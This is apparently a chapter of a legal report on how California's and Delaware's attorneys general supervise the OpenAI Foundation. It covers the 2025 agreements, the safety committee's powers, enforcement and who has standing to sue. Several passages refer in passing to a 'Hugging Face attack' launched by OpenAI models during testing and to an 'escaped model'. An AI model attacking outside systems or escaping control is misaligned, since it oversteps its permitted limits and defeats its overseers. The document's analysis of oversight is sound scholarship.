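Delaware's attorney general inherited a role from English common law, under which the Crown's attorney general protected gifts to charity. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, an attorney general used this authority to join the Kirby siblings in court. The Delaware Department of Justice relied on the same principle when it described Jennings as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Delaware's code also lets the attorney general investigate matters of public peace, safety and justice, and subpoena witnesses and evidence for that purpose.

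Delaware has no counterpart to California's system of registration and regular reports, so Jennings receives less routine information about charities. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that the state had a reputation for being fairly hands-off with companies and nonprofits. Jennings's review of OpenAI does not fit that reputation very well, since it lasted more than a year and her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Moelis could advise on whether the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group was large enough, but an investment bank would be less help in deciding whether the company's safety practices were adequate.

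A year after the recapitalization, Jennings's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, Karl Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Spotlight Delaware, 2 November 2026). It is unclear whether Jennings relied on charity law, consumer-protection law or the conditions in her Statement of No Objection. The legal basis affects what she can do with OpenAI's answers.

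If the attorney general is using her authority over charities, the main question is how the Foundation's directors behaved, including what they knew about the tests and whether they tried to stop them. If she is relying on the Statement of No Objection, the questions are narrower, such as whether OpenAI gave Kolter the safety information it had promised him. Under consumer-protection law, she would examine what OpenAI told the public and its customers, and she would not need to show that any director was at fault.

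An investigation of a charity need not rest on charity law. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena under section 8-19-9 of Alabama's code, part of the state's deceptive trade practices law. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation, its board members and its employees. Alabama's officials have much less reason to supervise OpenAI as a charity, because it is neither incorporated nor based there, but they can still demand documents from the Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are unusual because they can ask whether the directors have been faithful to the mission.

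### Whether an attorney general has to act

In California, the attorney general must keep the register of charities and let the public inspect it, but using the Supervision Act's stronger powers is optional. The attorney general "may" investigate, "may" demand testimony and "may" go to court. Section 12598 gives the office "primary responsibility" for supervising charities without setting out when it must step in. US courts generally won't order an attorney general to investigate or sue, because they regard that decision as a matter for the attorney general's judgment. People who think Bonta or Jennings has been too soft on OpenAI can write to them, campaign against them or look for their own grounds to sue, but they probably cannot force either attorney general to act.

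There are good reasons to let attorneys general decide whether to investigate. Some of the people who have asked the two offices to intervene had something to gain. Meta, which competes with OpenAI, urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. In April 2026, only weeks before Musk's lawsuit went to trial, OpenAI's Kwon asked both attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). If anyone could compel an investigation, companies would use attorneys general to harass their rivals. But this freedom also protects an official who does nothing because the target is powerful or the case would be expensive.

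Cost limits supervision. California cannot use registration fees to pay investigators, because Government Code section 12587 reserves the fees for running the register and putting reports online. Section 12598 lets the attorney general recover legal fees and other costs from the defendants, including the cost of auditors, consultants and experts. That could cover AI specialists, but the office would have to pay them first and then persuade a court to order repayment. The court may also make the charity pay, which takes money from the purpose the lawsuit was meant to protect, although the Foundation could easily afford it.

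Supervisors of charities also compete with other parts of the same office for attention. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Office of Impact Litigation* lists announcements from autumn 2026 about a lawsuit against the gunmaker Glock, a filing in the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, several disputes with the federal government over funding, and a large charity case. In that case, the Alfred I. duPont Charitable Trust and the Nemours Foundation agreed in October with Delaware and Florida to commit $950 million over 11 years, or about $86 million a year, to the health of Delaware's children. Jennings can clearly handle a charity with billions of dollars. But anyone can count the money committed under that agreement, whereas her office would find it harder to tell whether OpenAI had become more careful.

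Voters in both states elect their attorney general every four years. Both offices were on the ballot in November 2026, with new terms starting in January 2027. OpenAI's commitments to the states do not lapse when an official leaves, but a new attorney general can drop an investigation or start one that a predecessor avoided. The 2009 edition of the Supervision Act allows ten years for lawsuits to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property. A California attorney general elected in 2030 or even 2034 might therefore still be able to challenge something OpenAI did with charitable assets in 2025, unless the memorandum prevents it.

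A company can also put pressure on an attorney general by threatening to leave the state. California would lose jobs and tax revenue if OpenAI moved, and Delaware earns a large part of its income from companies that incorporate there. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to remain in California among the concessions he had won, along with the protection of charitable assets and the priority given to safety. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, also mentioned OpenAI's ties to his state that day, saying in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) that "calling Delaware its corporate home" was the one thing that had stayed constant at the company.

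States normally want to keep large employers, but that aim has nothing to do with whether AGI benefits humanity, and an official who wants it badly may settle for less on safety. These statements do not prove that any official did so. If OpenAI left California, the Foundation would still be subject to the Supervision Act unless it withdrew from the state almost completely, because the Act covers out-of-state charities. Reincorporating outside Delaware would do more to escape Jennings's authority, which rests mainly on the Foundation being a Delaware corporation, but she could try to block the move.

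### Were the states too lenient?

Critics of the 2025 agreements thought that both attorneys general had given away too much. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already urged them to reject a plan that would leave the nonprofit with a $100 billion stake in the business. It argued that OpenAI had plainly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, wanted the states to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent charity. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports objections from two members of the coalition. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected that the same people could serve on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, and counted "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity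 saw no meaningful change, since the nonprofit still operated under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee.

The coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit. In the 1990s it moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary, and it eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Weissman of Public Citizen similarly wanted a for-profit OpenAI to pay an entirely separate nonprofit for control of the business. In October 2024 he estimated that it should pay at least $30 billion.

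This would have dealt with the conflicts of interest, because the new charity's directors would have had no connection to OpenAI. But the charity would have had no power to stop the release of a dangerous model. A health insurer's charitable purpose can survive as a grant-making fund, whereas Not for Private Gain argued that OpenAI's mission depended on keeping control of the company. If safety is the main concern, Bonta and Jennings were probably right not to follow the Blue Cross example.

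Other critics accepted that the Foundation should keep control but doubted that it would use that control. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, said the safety committee needed more independence to work well. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more hopeful. He read the agreement as giving the committee a "pretty active role", but said much would depend on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI. The criticism about independence is more serious than the one about money, because Bonta and Jennings could have insisted on a Foundation board with few or no members in common with the company's, but settled for a small number of separate directors.

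Both offices defended the result. Bonta cited a year-and-a-half investigation and "extensive negotiations" over the concessions, and promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI". Jennings called the negotiation "long and intensive" and said it had produced a structure in which safety came first. They could fairly add that a lawsuit might have failed, because courts defer so much to directors, and that even without a lawsuit OpenAI had given up its original plan to end nonprofit control.

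Bonta kept watching OpenAI. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena the next month, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Delaware served its own subpoena soon afterwards. However, both investigations began after OpenAI had made the attack public, and neither state is known to have discovered the problem through its own supervision of the charity.

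## The 2025 agreements between OpenAI and two states

Charity law gives the attorneys general of California and Delaware broad powers over OpenAI but few precise rules to hold it to. Their October 2025 agreements with OpenAI added some. California's memorandum is six pages long (California Department of Justice, 2025). Its first 21 paragraphs set out how OpenAI will govern itself and what it will report to the state, and the last seven cover matters such as disputes and termination. Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, issued her Statement of No Objection the day after the memorandum, with nearly the same commitments.

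The memorandum has only two parties, California's attorney general and the Foundation. Much of it concerns what OpenAI Group, the company that trains and releases the models, will do. If the company ignores a paragraph about its conduct, the state's contract claim is against the Foundation, the charity that controls the company.

### The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group

Under paragraph 2, the Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock. It can also remove them, but so can stockholders. As Not for Private Gain pointed out in November 2025, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation lets stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Investors could therefore remove a director who was too cautious for them, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

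Such a vote would be hard to win if the Foundation opposed it. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support a dismissal. Not for Private Gain estimates that a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the required share to about 86%. Microsoft, whose stake at closing was slightly larger than the Foundation's, could block a dismissal by voting with the Foundation.

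Paragraph 7 lists steps that OpenAI Group cannot take without the Foundation's written approval. These include rewriting its mission, changing its governance guidelines, selling material assets, issuing more Class N shares and creating new stock that votes on directors. The list protects the Foundation from the company's other stockholders, but it does not stop the Foundation's own directors from giving up control, since paragraph 2 leaves that decision to them.

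Most of those directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not for Private Gain's letters, told Obsolete that this overlap significantly undermined the power to hire and fire. Todor Markov, another former employee, was less pessimistic, arguing that directors on both boards still owe a fiduciary duty to the mission, so the attorneys general can still intervene. Markov is right about the law, but an attorney general can enforce that duty only after learning what the directors decided and why.

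### Safety decisions and the committee

Paragraph 8 concerns a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation that requires the board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' returns, when it decides safety and security issues. The clause relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate to change how a board exercises its powers. Without the clause, the directors would have to balance safety against profit.

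The clause applies to everything the Safety and Security Committee decides in that role, but the memorandum doesn't otherwise define a safety or security issue. Not for Private Gain regretted that it does not expressly cover lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. The group later asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI has not publicly explained which issues it counts as safety or security issues.

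Directors could also use the mission to justify considering money in a safety decision. A director is not allowed to argue that delaying a model would cost stockholders $5 billion, but may argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor build AGI first. On that view, OpenAI's commercial success is part of its mission. A court would find it difficult to tell whether the director believed this argument, unless minutes or messages showed that the real concern was revenue.

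The Foundation has a financial interest of its own, because its warrant pays out only if OpenAI Group's share price rises steeply. Not for Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. Paragraph 8 seems to rule out that motive too, since the Foundation is a stockholder and the warrant's value is a pecuniary interest.

The committee started with much less power than it has now. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). Under paragraph 9, it remains a committee of the Foundation and keeps the authority the board gave it in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. The Foundation and OpenAI Group must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right must be "consistent with current practice",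 meaning practice before the recapitalization. OpenAI has published neither the consent nor the contract, so outsiders cannot tell what that practice was.

Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board but may attend all its meetings and receive whatever information its directors regularly get. The other members may sit on both boards. Under paragraph 11, the committee can demand safety measures and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee therefore doesn't have to prove that the company has broken its safety policy.

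The Hugging Face attack came from models being tested, and it is less clear whether the committee can stop a test. Paragraph 9 gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", which covers testing. But paragraph 11 mentions measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model. OpenAI could argue that this is an upper limit, so that the committee may block a product but not a training run. The more natural reading is that the committee can order any measure that reduces risk, because pausing a test is usually milder than cancelling a product.

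A committee of part-time directors needs staff to do this work. Paragraph 13 obliges OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the people, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This is one of the strongest terms in the memorandum, but it helps only if the Foundation asks for these resources.

### What OpenAI has to tell the states

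Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. Delaware law does not require PBCs to report to the public, so this was a real concession. But paragraph 17 does not list what the report must cover, and OpenAI could probably comply without mentioning any safety incidents.

The private meetings under paragraph 18 may be more useful. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI has to provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings. The state can therefore ask about safety regularly without opening an investigation, although paragraph 18 does not entitle it to particular documents.

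Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's charter
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights
- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California

Under paragraph 20, Bonta's office can hire experts to study a transaction that requires notice and bill the Foundation for their reasonable costs. The paragraph covers only these transactions, so the office cannot use it to bill the Foundation for AI specialists who investigate an escaped model.

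### Delaware's terms compared

The Delaware Department of Justice said Jennings's decision not to object was conditional on her terms. The table matches those terms with California's, using the paragraph numbers that Not for Private Gain compiled.

| Subject | California | Delaware | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters stay in California | 1 | None | Promise, subject to the directors' duties |
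| Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors | 2 | 1 | Promise, while it holds Class N stock |
| Both organizations keep the same mission | 3 | 2 | Promise |
| OpenAI Group publishes the OpenAI Charter | 4 | 3 | Promise about a document OpenAI wrote |
| Foundation directors serve the mission | 5 | 4 | Promise that largely restates existing law |
| Foundation holds charitable assets in California | 6 | None | Representation, with a promise to follow its purpose |
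| Foundation approves major changes | 7 | 5 | Promise, with details in other documents |
| Only the mission counts on safety | 8 | 6 | Description of OpenAI Group's certificate |
| Committee has an approval right | 9 | 7 | Promise to sign a separate contract |
| Committee chair stays off OpenAI Group's board | 10 | 8 | Promise |
| Committee can halt releases | 11 | 9 | Representation and promise |
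| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others | 12 | 10 | Promise, loosely worded |
| Foundation gets free staff and resources | 13 | 11 | Promise to sign a separate contract |
| Second director serves only the Foundation | 14 | 12 | Promise with a one-year deadline |
| Most OpenAI Group directors are independent | 15 | 13 | Promise that its own board interprets |
| Conflict-of-interest policies and board committees | 16 | 14 | Promise |
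| Annual public report | 17 | 15 | Promise |
| Regular meetings with the state | 18 | 16 | Promise |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 | Promise |
| Experts at the Foundation's expense | 20 | 18 | Promise |
| Training for directors on both boards | 21 | 19 | Promise |

Delaware's terms leave out what mattered only to California, such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters. The two states' safety clauses are worded almost identically. California's refers to OpenAI Group's "Board" and Delaware's to its "directors". Delaware's wording might make it slightly easier to hold an individual director responsible.

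The two documents differ more in form than in content. The memorandum is a contract, so Bonta can sue over a broken term without showing that any director violated a fiduciary duty. Delaware's document is the attorney general's decision not to oppose a transaction, subject to conditions. If OpenAI fails to meet them, the most obvious consequence is that Jennings may object after all and use her existing powers over charities. Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

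### Promises, representations and references to other documents

The first 21 paragraphs of the memorandum come under the heading "Representations", but the next line is "It is therefore agreed". The difference between a representation and a contract term affects what California would have to prove. A representation is a statement that the other side relies on when it makes a deal. If it was false, the other side may be able to get out of the deal, but a statement that was true in October 2025 doesn't become false because OpenAI later changes its mind. A contract term is a promise about future conduct, so OpenAI would breach it by no longer doing what it promised.

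A court would probably treat most of the memorandum's paragraphs as contract terms. They mainly concern what OpenAI "will" do, and the signatories confirmed that they had authority to bind their parties. The memorandum also continues until both sides agree in writing to end it, which would make little sense if its terms stopped applying once the recapitalization closed.

Paragraph 8 is harder to classify. According to its wording, OpenAI Group's certificate "contains a provision" about safety decisions, which was true in October 2025. If the company later wanted to delete that provision, the Foundation would have to approve the deletion under paragraph 7, because the provision is in Article III of the certificate. But OpenAI could argue that the Foundation would not have to give the 21 days' notice in paragraph 19, because the mission itself would not change. The state could reply that the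 parties agreed to paragraph 8 too, and that it would be worthless if OpenAI could delete the provision the day after closing. The state has the better argument, but it would not need one if the agreement expressly forbade the deletion.

OpenAI could change some of the other documents more easily. Paragraph 4 identifies the OpenAI Charter by its web address, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to seek approval or give notice before editing that page. It is also unclear whether "as published" refers to the 2025 text or the page's current text. One of Jennings's lawyers called the Charter "one of the key concessions" in the negotiations, but Not for Private Gain thinks the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project would legally bind OpenAI Group only if the company put that promise in its certificate.

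The committee's powers are better protected than the Charter. The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, although paragraph 11 does not specify how far in advance. OpenAI Group and the Foundation can amend the contract that sets the terms of the approval right and send the state a copy afterward. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* had recommended putting more detail about safety into OpenAI Group's charter, because a charter is public and durable. That charter contains the safety clause, but the terms of the approval right are in the contract, which is private.

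### Taking OpenAI to court over the memorandum

Both parties accepted the San Francisco court's authority in paragraph 24, so California would not have to argue about where to sue. Under paragraph 27, OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own. The memorandum has no expiry date, so in principle it will still bind the Foundation decades from now.

The easiest terms to enforce are those that depend on facts a judge can readily check, such as whether OpenAI Group published a report or whether the committee's chair joined its board. Paragraph 12 would be much harder to rule on. It says OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, and almost any measure might be enough. Paragraph 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent but lets the board itself decide who is. A judge could probably intervene only if the board's decision was dishonest or absurd.

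The Foundation might respond to a claim about OpenAI Group's conduct by pointing out that the company never signed. This defence is weak where the Foundation could have prevented the breach, for instance by replacing the company's directors. It is stronger where the breach was an employee's mistake that nobody at the Foundation knew about. Tech Policy Press warned before the deal that the attorneys general might end up supervising a nonprofit "that lacks the power to execute their judgment". The Class N stock and the committee's approval right partly address that concern because they give the Foundation powers that a court could order it to use.

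Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the terms on its subject, and no other understanding binds the parties, "oral or otherwise". According to Obsolete, Altman wrote on the day of the recapitalization that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave California if sued. Bonta could not enforce that assurance.

The memorandum also lacks several terms that would make it easier to enforce. It sets no penalty for a breach, and California would have trouble proving a financial loss from a breach like a late report, so the state would normally have to ask a court to order OpenAI to comply. No outside monitor checks OpenAI's statements or visits its laboratories. The parties did not ask a judge to enter their terms as a consent judgment, which would have turned them into court orders. OpenAI would therefore be in contempt only if California proved a breach and obtained an order,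 and OpenAI then violated that order.

The memorandum also gives no enforcement rights to anyone outside the two parties. An OpenAI employee who knew that the company was ignoring the committee could tell Bonta's office, but would have no obvious right to sue under the memorandum. If the attorney general chose not to act, the terms would have little practical effect.

### If notice arrives at 5:30 pm on a Friday

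Suppose OpenAI Group wants to let ordinary stockholders elect three of its directors. This would weaken the Class N stock, so the Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before consenting. The notice reaches the attorney general's office at 5:30 pm on Friday 5 March 2027.

Paragraph 20 treats anything that arrives after 5 pm on a business day as filed on the next business day, so the notice counts as filed on Monday 8 March. The memorandum counts calendar days. If the count starts the day after filing, as it normally does in California, the twenty-first day is Monday 29 March. To be safe, the Foundation should wait until Tuesday 30 March to consent. If the notice had arrived an hour earlier, the period would have ended on Friday 26 March.

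All this assumes that the notice is complete. It must include "all material facts" that the attorney general needs to evaluate the change, or it does not count as filed. A notice that left out the text of the amendment would clearly be incomplete, and one that failed to mention that an investor had demanded the three seats in return for money probably would be too. But the memorandum does not specify who decides whether a notice is complete, or how quickly the state must object. The state might object on day 20 and insist that the 21 days had never begun, and a judge might have to decide.

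During the 21 days, the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, request more information and try to negotiate. He can't veto the amendment, so to stop it he would have to ask a judge for an injunction. Paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination", which suggests that the state will reach some decision, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to wait for that decision or obey it.

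If the Foundation consented on 22 March, it would breach paragraph 19, and the state could prove the breach with little more than the dates. If it waited until 30 March, it would comply with paragraph 19, and the state would need another argument. A good one is that the Foundation promised in paragraph 2 to keep the sole power to appoint directors while it holds Class N stock. The state could also argue that the directors violated their fiduciary duties by giving away part of the charity's control.

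A subtler amendment, such as one letting stockholders dismiss half the board each year instead of a third, would be harder to challenge. The Foundation would still have to give notice if the change materially reduced its Class N rights, but it never promised to be the only one who could remove directors. Once the 21 days had passed, the state would have to rely mainly on charity law. In either case, the state should act before the amendment takes effect, since a judge may be reluctant to undo it after investors have bought shares because of it.

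### Can California still challenge the recapitalization?

California's main promise, in paragraph 22, is that the attorney general "shall not object to the Recapitalization". A lawsuit to undo the recapitalization would be an objection in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could also argue that investors have since put in more than $100 billion on the understanding that the question was settled.

The state could cite paragraph 28, in which the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", which on its own would seem to allow any lawsuit. But judges try to give every clause of a contract some effect, and paragraph 22 would have none if the state could still challenge the recapitalization for any reason. The two paragraphs are consistent if the state gave up its right to object to the recapitalization as long as the conditions in paragraph 22 held, and kept all its other rights.

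Those conditions leave some room for a challenge. The promise depends on OpenAI's information having included every fact material to the review, and on the Foundation's board having approved the deal. Bonta also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the charity. The promise also depends on there having been no material change in OpenAI's business that would require it to update its information. A court would probably apply this last condition only to changes before closing. Its literal wording might cover later changes too, but then California could reopen the deal whenever OpenAI grew.

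EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of Californian nonprofits, thinks OpenAI may have failed to disclose important facts. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a May 2026 letter in which the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The coalition cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that it believed raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It also asked for an independent valuation of the charity's assets.

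To reopen the deal, California would have to show that the messages were material to its review and that OpenAI had left them out of the information it provided. Only OpenAI and Bonta's office know what the office had seen by October 2025. If it had already read the messages, the coalition's argument would fail, however embarrassing they were at trial.

California's promise not to object to the recapitalization has no effect on lawsuits about what OpenAI did afterwards. Under paragraph 23, each party keeps all its rights in litigation over other matters, so California can sue over a dangerous test or a contract involving a conflict of interest without first challenging the recapitalization. The promise also does not bind Delaware or private claimants, because they are not parties to the memorandum.

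### The first year

In September 2026 Not for Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 of the commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five, including the Foundation's control and the committee's power to halt releases. It "presumed" compliance with eight more, including the regular meetings with the states, because it had seen no sign of a breach but could not check. Three commitments were "potentially noncompliant", and the other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Not for Private Gain opposes the restructuring and had no reason to be generous, so its assessment is good evidence that OpenAI has kept the terms outsiders can observe, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

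The three potential breaches concerned safety decisions, the Foundation's resources and the independence of OpenAI Group's directors. On safety, Not for Private Gain relied mostly on the Hugging Face attack. The attack suggests that OpenAI handled its tests badly, but proving a breach of the safety clause would require evidence that directors put something other than the mission first. The evidence on resources is stronger. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that gives a Foundation committee the final decision on releases.

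Kolter's testimony supports OpenAI better. He said that besides the two delays the committee formally requested, its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions. OpenAI also announced that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The clearest change of the year was to the Foundation's board. Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation. In July the Foundation added two directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but both also joined OpenAI Group's board, and both their companies are OpenAI customers. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is a researcher who from 2017 to 2021 led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became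 a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters that concern OpenAI.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Paragraph 14 of California's agreement is worded slightly differently, requiring "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means already serving in October 2025, meeting this requirement would have required someone to leave OpenAI Group's board, and nobody did. But the word could also mean serving at the deadline, and California would gain little by arguing otherwise.

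In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The memorandum is weak by that standard because outsiders can't verify most of what the committee does.

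The *OpenAI Report Card*, published around the anniversary of the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It described Christiano's appointment as a last-minute public relations move, although OpenAI made it seven weeks before the deadline. Its complaint about the board as a whole is stronger, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The people who would have to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. The website overstates the memorandum when it claims that the Foundation must staff the committee properly. Paragraph 13 only requires OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs.

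Neither OpenAI nor the two states are known to have answered the report card directly. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" and credited the attorneys general with helping to strengthen it. The states responded to the Hugging Face attack with subpoenas, and California filed its November lawsuit in the San Francisco court that the memorandum designates. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings had not given California the information it wanted. The claims listed on the complaint's first page do not include breach of contract.

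## Who has standing to sue

California Attorney General Rob Bonta could sue OpenAI in November 2026 without showing that the company had harmed him, because his office represents the public. Most other people who think the OpenAI Foundation has neglected its mission lack standing, so a judge would dismiss their case before considering how OpenAI tests its models.

### Why the attorney general comes first

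With narrow exceptions, only the attorney general could traditionally sue to enforce the terms of a charitable gift, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions*. A trustee could sue a fellow trustee, and a suit could also come from someone with a special interest, usually one of a small group of people the charity served.

The rule exists mainly because a charity's beneficiaries are too scattered to protect themselves. Justice Traynor observed in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) that usually nobody is willing to take on the burden of suing for them.

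The rule also protects charities from lawsuits by strangers. OpenAI would be especially exposed without it, since everyone alive is a beneficiary of its mission. One person could sue because a release was too fast, and another because it was too slow. The Foundation would also have had less reason to sign the memorandum if anyone could have sued it the next day over the same issues.

The drawback is that if the attorney general does not act, nobody does. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) noted that California had more than 110,000 registered charities, with over $850 billion in assets. No state office can watch them all closely. The California Attorney General (2022) agreed, and filed a brief in that case supporting a director's right to sue. An attorney general can also investigate a dispute and get the law wrong, as one did in *Holt*.

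For OpenAI, the main concern is that an attorney general might knowingly settle for too little, and that nobody else could then ask a judge to review the settlement. The number of charities that attorneys general oversee is less of a concern here, because two attorneys general spent more than a year on OpenAI's restructuring alone.

### Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code

California has partly dealt with this problem by letting some insiders sue. Its statutes named only the attorney general until a new nonprofit law took effect in 1980. Under *Corporations Code section 5142*, which was part of that law, the following may sue over a breach of a charitable trust:

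- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name
- an officer of the corporation
- a director of the corporation
- a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets
- the attorney general, or a relator

A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if the charity breaks the conditions of a gift. A relator is a private person whom the attorney general permits to sue in the public's name. The other plaintiffs on the list can sue without permission, but the attorney general must receive notice and may join the case.

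Two related sections deal with directors' misconduct. Section 5233 covers self-dealing and has a similar list of plaintiffs, though any private plaintiff must make the attorney general a party. Section 5223 lets a director ask a court to remove another director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or certain breaches of duty.

Section 5142 lets a judge cancel or block a contract only if all the parties to it are in the lawsuit and it is fair to do so, according to the text on FindLaw. The judge may not do either if one of those parties has already paid or performed in good faith, without actual notice of the charitable restriction. A Foundation director who wanted to cancel a deal with a chip supplier would therefore have to sue the supplier too, and might fail if the supplier had already delivered the chips.

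### Whether section 5142 covers the Foundation

OpenAI has argued that the internal affairs doctrine keeps section 5142 from applying to the Foundation. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit, rejected this in a footnote to her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She reasoned that the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its headquarters and main activities there, and had allegedly breached its duties there.

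The footnote helps anyone who wants to sue OpenAI in California, but it does not settle the question. State courts don't have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of California law. The footnote also doesn't discuss whether "the corporation" in section 5142 includes one formed in another state. Finally, Musk was suing as a donor, and a donor's dispute with a charity is less of an internal affair than one director's lawsuit against the rest of the board. OpenAI would probably raise the objection again if a director sued.

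Delaware has no list like California's. Its attorney general can clearly sue, and members of a Delaware nonprofit can generally sue in its name, much as stockholders can sue for a company. Whether directors can sue is less certain. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Supreme Court of Delaware refused to let a director of an ordinary company sue on its behalf, partly because the stockholders could already do so. A charity has no stockholders, so its directors have a better argument for an exception, but they would have to persuade a court to make one.

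The table compares the two states' rules for lawsuits about a charity's purpose. Several Delaware entries are predictions because the state has fewer statutes and decisions on the subject.

| Possible plaintiff | California | Delaware | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes | Bonta and Jennings |
| Current director | Yes | Unsettled | The Foundation's eleven directors |
| Former director | Only to continue a suit begun while in office | Probably only to contest the removal | Helen Toner |
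| Member | Yes, in the charity's name | Yes, in the charity's name | Possibly the same people as the directors |
| Donor with a restricted gift | Often | Doubtful, unless the gift agreement provides for it | Musk says he is one |
| Ordinary donor | No | No | Anyone who gave without conditions |
| Relator | Yes, with permission | No application process like California's | Bonta's office refused Musk |
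| Employee | No, unless also an officer of the charity | No | Researchers at OpenAI Group |
| Competitor | No | No | xAI and Meta |
| Member of the public | No | No | Everyone else |

Employees, competitors and members of the public can still sue under other laws over their own injuries. OpenAI Group's stockholders have separate rights that concern the company, not the charity.

### Directors who sue their own board

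In *Holt*, the lawsuit over the osteopathic college, California's attorney general opposed the three trustees who had sued. He had reviewed the college's new plans, decided that they would not harm the public interest, and refused to make the trustees relators. He also argued that only the attorney general had the power to sue.

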